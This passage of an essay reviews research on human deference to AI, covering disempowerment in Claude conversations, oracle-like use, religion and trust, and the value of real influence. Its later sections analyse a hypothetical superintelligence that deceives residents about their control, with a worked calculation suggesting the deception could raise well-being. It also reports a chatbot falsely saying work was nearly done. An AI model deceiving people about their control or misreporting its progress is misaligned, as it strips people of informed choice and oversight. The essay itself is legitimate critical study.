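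Beacock's interviews also fit the idea that people look to AI for order. Interviewees with less predictable lives used it for more sensitive problems and reported the largest gains. One woman who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends called her chatbot her adviser and her "big sister". But she had more problems to solve and fewer people to ask, so she may have wanted help rather than order. Beacock and colleagues add that some of the gains people felt may have been illusory.

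### How people defer to AI now

The largest study of deference to AI is by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with it during a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call these outcomes situational disempowerment.

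A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what she did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each outcome, from none to severe. Asking whether to send a message now counted as mild potential for acting against one's values, and handing over decisions throughout one's life counted as severe. When people rated some of the same conversations, Claude's ratings were within one level of theirs more than 95% of the time.

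Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, which would still be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Some users treated Claude as an authority to obey. They called it "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and said it knew better than they did. Some of this was role play. More often, users who gave Claude authority treated it as an expert or mentor, which may be no stranger than deferring to a doctor.

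The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. People can evidently be pleased with a proxy that is failing them, as long as they don't notice. But approval was well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because the researchers often identified these cases by the users' regret. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and later told Claude things like "it wasn't me".

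These figures are rough. The study covered only one company's assistant and looked at each conversation separately, so it missed anyone who regretted following advice but never came back to say so. Users also chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

Sharma and colleagues consider deference disempowering only if it distorts people's beliefs or leads them to judge or act against their values. Adults sometimes willingly give up authority in a relationship without being disempowered in this sense, and even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on what he cares about. By the same reasoning, a resident who wrongly thinks the system will save the valley for her is disempowered, but one who knows that she can't save it need not be. The measure is therefore useful for detecting false beliefs about control, but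 not for measuring how much control people have lost.

People may also defer more than they realise. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people treat AI as an all-knowing authority on personal questions, for example by asking it whether to quit a job rather than asking for options to consider. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, this use became more common between 2023 and 2026. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who underestimated how often they used AI this way. When they saw the figures, many were surprised and dissatisfied, and planned to do it less. People who agree to donate their chats may be unusually reflective, but their reaction shows that people can be comfortable with their reliance on AI partly because they haven't noticed it.

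There is little sign so far that following AI's personal advice makes people happier. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a trial by Luettgau and others in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. Sharma and colleagues cite this trial and another by Kirk and others, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. However, *Tailored to you* also describes an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

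Whether people feel capable themselves may matter more. Dolan (2026), in *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence*, reports that people who had a sense of personal control or felt competent with new technology had more positive experiences of AI. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* cites studies linking heavier dependence on AI to less self-confidence and less independent problem-solving. These links don't establish causation, but they resemble the findings on people who relied heavily on exercise instructors.

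Reliance can also grow with use. In a 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day. When the conversations were personal, people came to prefer AI more, and humans less, for discussing personal matters. Conversations about other topics did not have this effect.

Most of these people were asking for advice or support, and people may be warier of giving AI a whole job. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries. People were most willing to use an AI companion for everyday tasks, then an AI to discuss a minor mental health problem, then an AI teacher for their child, and least willing to use an AI doctor. Trust in online information predicted their willingness best, while loneliness was only weakly related to wanting a companion. This suggests that people hand over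 roles mainly because they expect AI to do them well, and less because they need comfort, though their answers may be different now that AI is far more capable.

### Thinking about God and trusting AI

People who are used to relying on a higher power might find it easier to rely on a superintelligence. Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments, with 2,462 participants, in which thinking about God made people more willing to consider AI recommendations on subjects including food, investment funds and dental procedures. According to the researchers, thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. Data on 53,563 people from 21 countries who could use automated financial advisers also supported the finding.

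In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (2024), Moore, Schroeder and colleagues repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures, and found no reliable effect. FORRT lists correlations between 0.00 and 0.03 for four of the five. Moore's team did not repeat the other three experiments and could not identify why the results differed.

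In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) proposed that the effect depends on how well participants followed the instructions and on what they already thought of AI. That is possible, since someone who skips the task of writing about God may not think about God at all. But people who follow instructions carefully may differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing the two groups after the experiment could mislead. Researchers could test the proposal more convincingly by measuring attitudes to AI and predicting who should show the effect before they run the experiment.

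*How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, a Japanese study, also casts doubt on the proposed explanation. Writing about God made people feel smaller, but it didn't make them think worse of human abilities or prefer AI. The evidence so far suggests that briefly thinking about God does little or nothing to make people trust AI.

Long-held religious belief could still matter. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans and found that people who were more religious asked AI for moral advice more often. This was mainly because they asked more people for moral advice in general, and to a lesser extent because they saw AI as more of an authority. Yet *God or the Machine* (2026) found that people who were more religious had more negative attitudes to AI. These findings are compatible, since a person can worry about what AI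 will do to society and still ask it for moral advice.

Some residents might also rely on the superintelligence instead of God, if people can swap one source of order for another. In an experiment with 1,400 people, *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* found that reading about advances in AI lowered religious conviction more than reading about other scientific advances. Other residents might see the superintelligence as a false god and refuse its help.

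### Whether feeling represented is enough

Two residents could lead equally happy lives, ask the system for the same things and get them. Both believe that it acts because they ask, but only the first is right, because the system had decided everything before the second spoke.

If only experience matters, their lives are equally good. The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged this view in 1974 by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. He thought people would have reason to refuse, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. Defenders of the view can answer that people might refuse because they are attached to their current lives or fear the machine will break. Someone who learned that she had been in the machine all along might choose to stay.

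But unlike someone in Nozick's machine, the second resident has real friends and a knee that really is better. She lacks only the influence she thinks she has. How serious that loss is seems to depend on what she asked for. Few people would mind learning that they had never controlled the temperature of their bathwater. But if she spent ten years trying to persuade the system to spare an orchard it had never planned to cut down, she wasted her effort, and her pride in saving the orchard is mistaken. Her life seems worse for that even if she never finds out, just as a scholar's life seems worse if her colleagues only pretended to read her books.

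The finding that people paid to choose between shapes supports this view only slightly, because they may have been paying for the feeling of choosing rather than for actual influence. Researchers could separate the two by offering people either real influence that they wouldn't notice or a convincing illusion of influence.

People can value real influence without requiring everyone to use it. A monk who vows obedience gives up many choices but may live more as he wants than he did before. A resident who finds decisions exhausting might likewise ask the system to run her life. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users' approval of disempowering conversations might partly reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also warn that giving up authority can lead to harm, especially without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

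This defence is strongest when someone knows what the system wants and can change her mind, as a monk can leave his monastery. It doesn't cover the deceived resident, because she never agreed to be ruled by a system with other goals. A resident also can't give up her neighbours' influence for them. She can let the system choose her meals and her job, but her neighbours may still want a say in what happens to the valley.

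Even someone who cares only about experience has reasons to worry about false beliefs. A resident who wrongly believes the system would stop if she asked may see no need to help her neighbours keep a power station of their own. She may also discover the truth. *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* argues that people who realise an AI has been serving other goals may distrust it and reject it entirely.

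Ordinary failures don't always have that effect. One business owner Beacock's team interviewed had asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly reported that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot because she thought it had helped her so much in other ways. A betrayal is harder to forgive than a mistake like this. A patient who feels betrayed by her doctor can usually find another, but a resident who stopped trusting the superintelligence might still need it for food and electricity.

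The risk of exposure can make a deceived resident worse off than if she had always known the truth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her well-being is 8 out of 10 each year while she believes the deception and 3 each year after she learns the truth, and that it would have been a steady 6 if she had known from the start. If she has a 5% chance of finding out each year, her well-being averages about 6.8 over ten years, which is better than if she had known. Over thirty years, the average falls to about 5.5, which is worse. This assumes that she never recovers from the discovery, and many people probably would, at least in part.

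However, a superintelligence might be able to reduce the chance of exposure to almost zero. The average would then stay close to 8, and someone who cared only about the resident's experience would have to prefer the deception. Anyone who still thinks the deception wrongs her must believe that something besides her experience matters.
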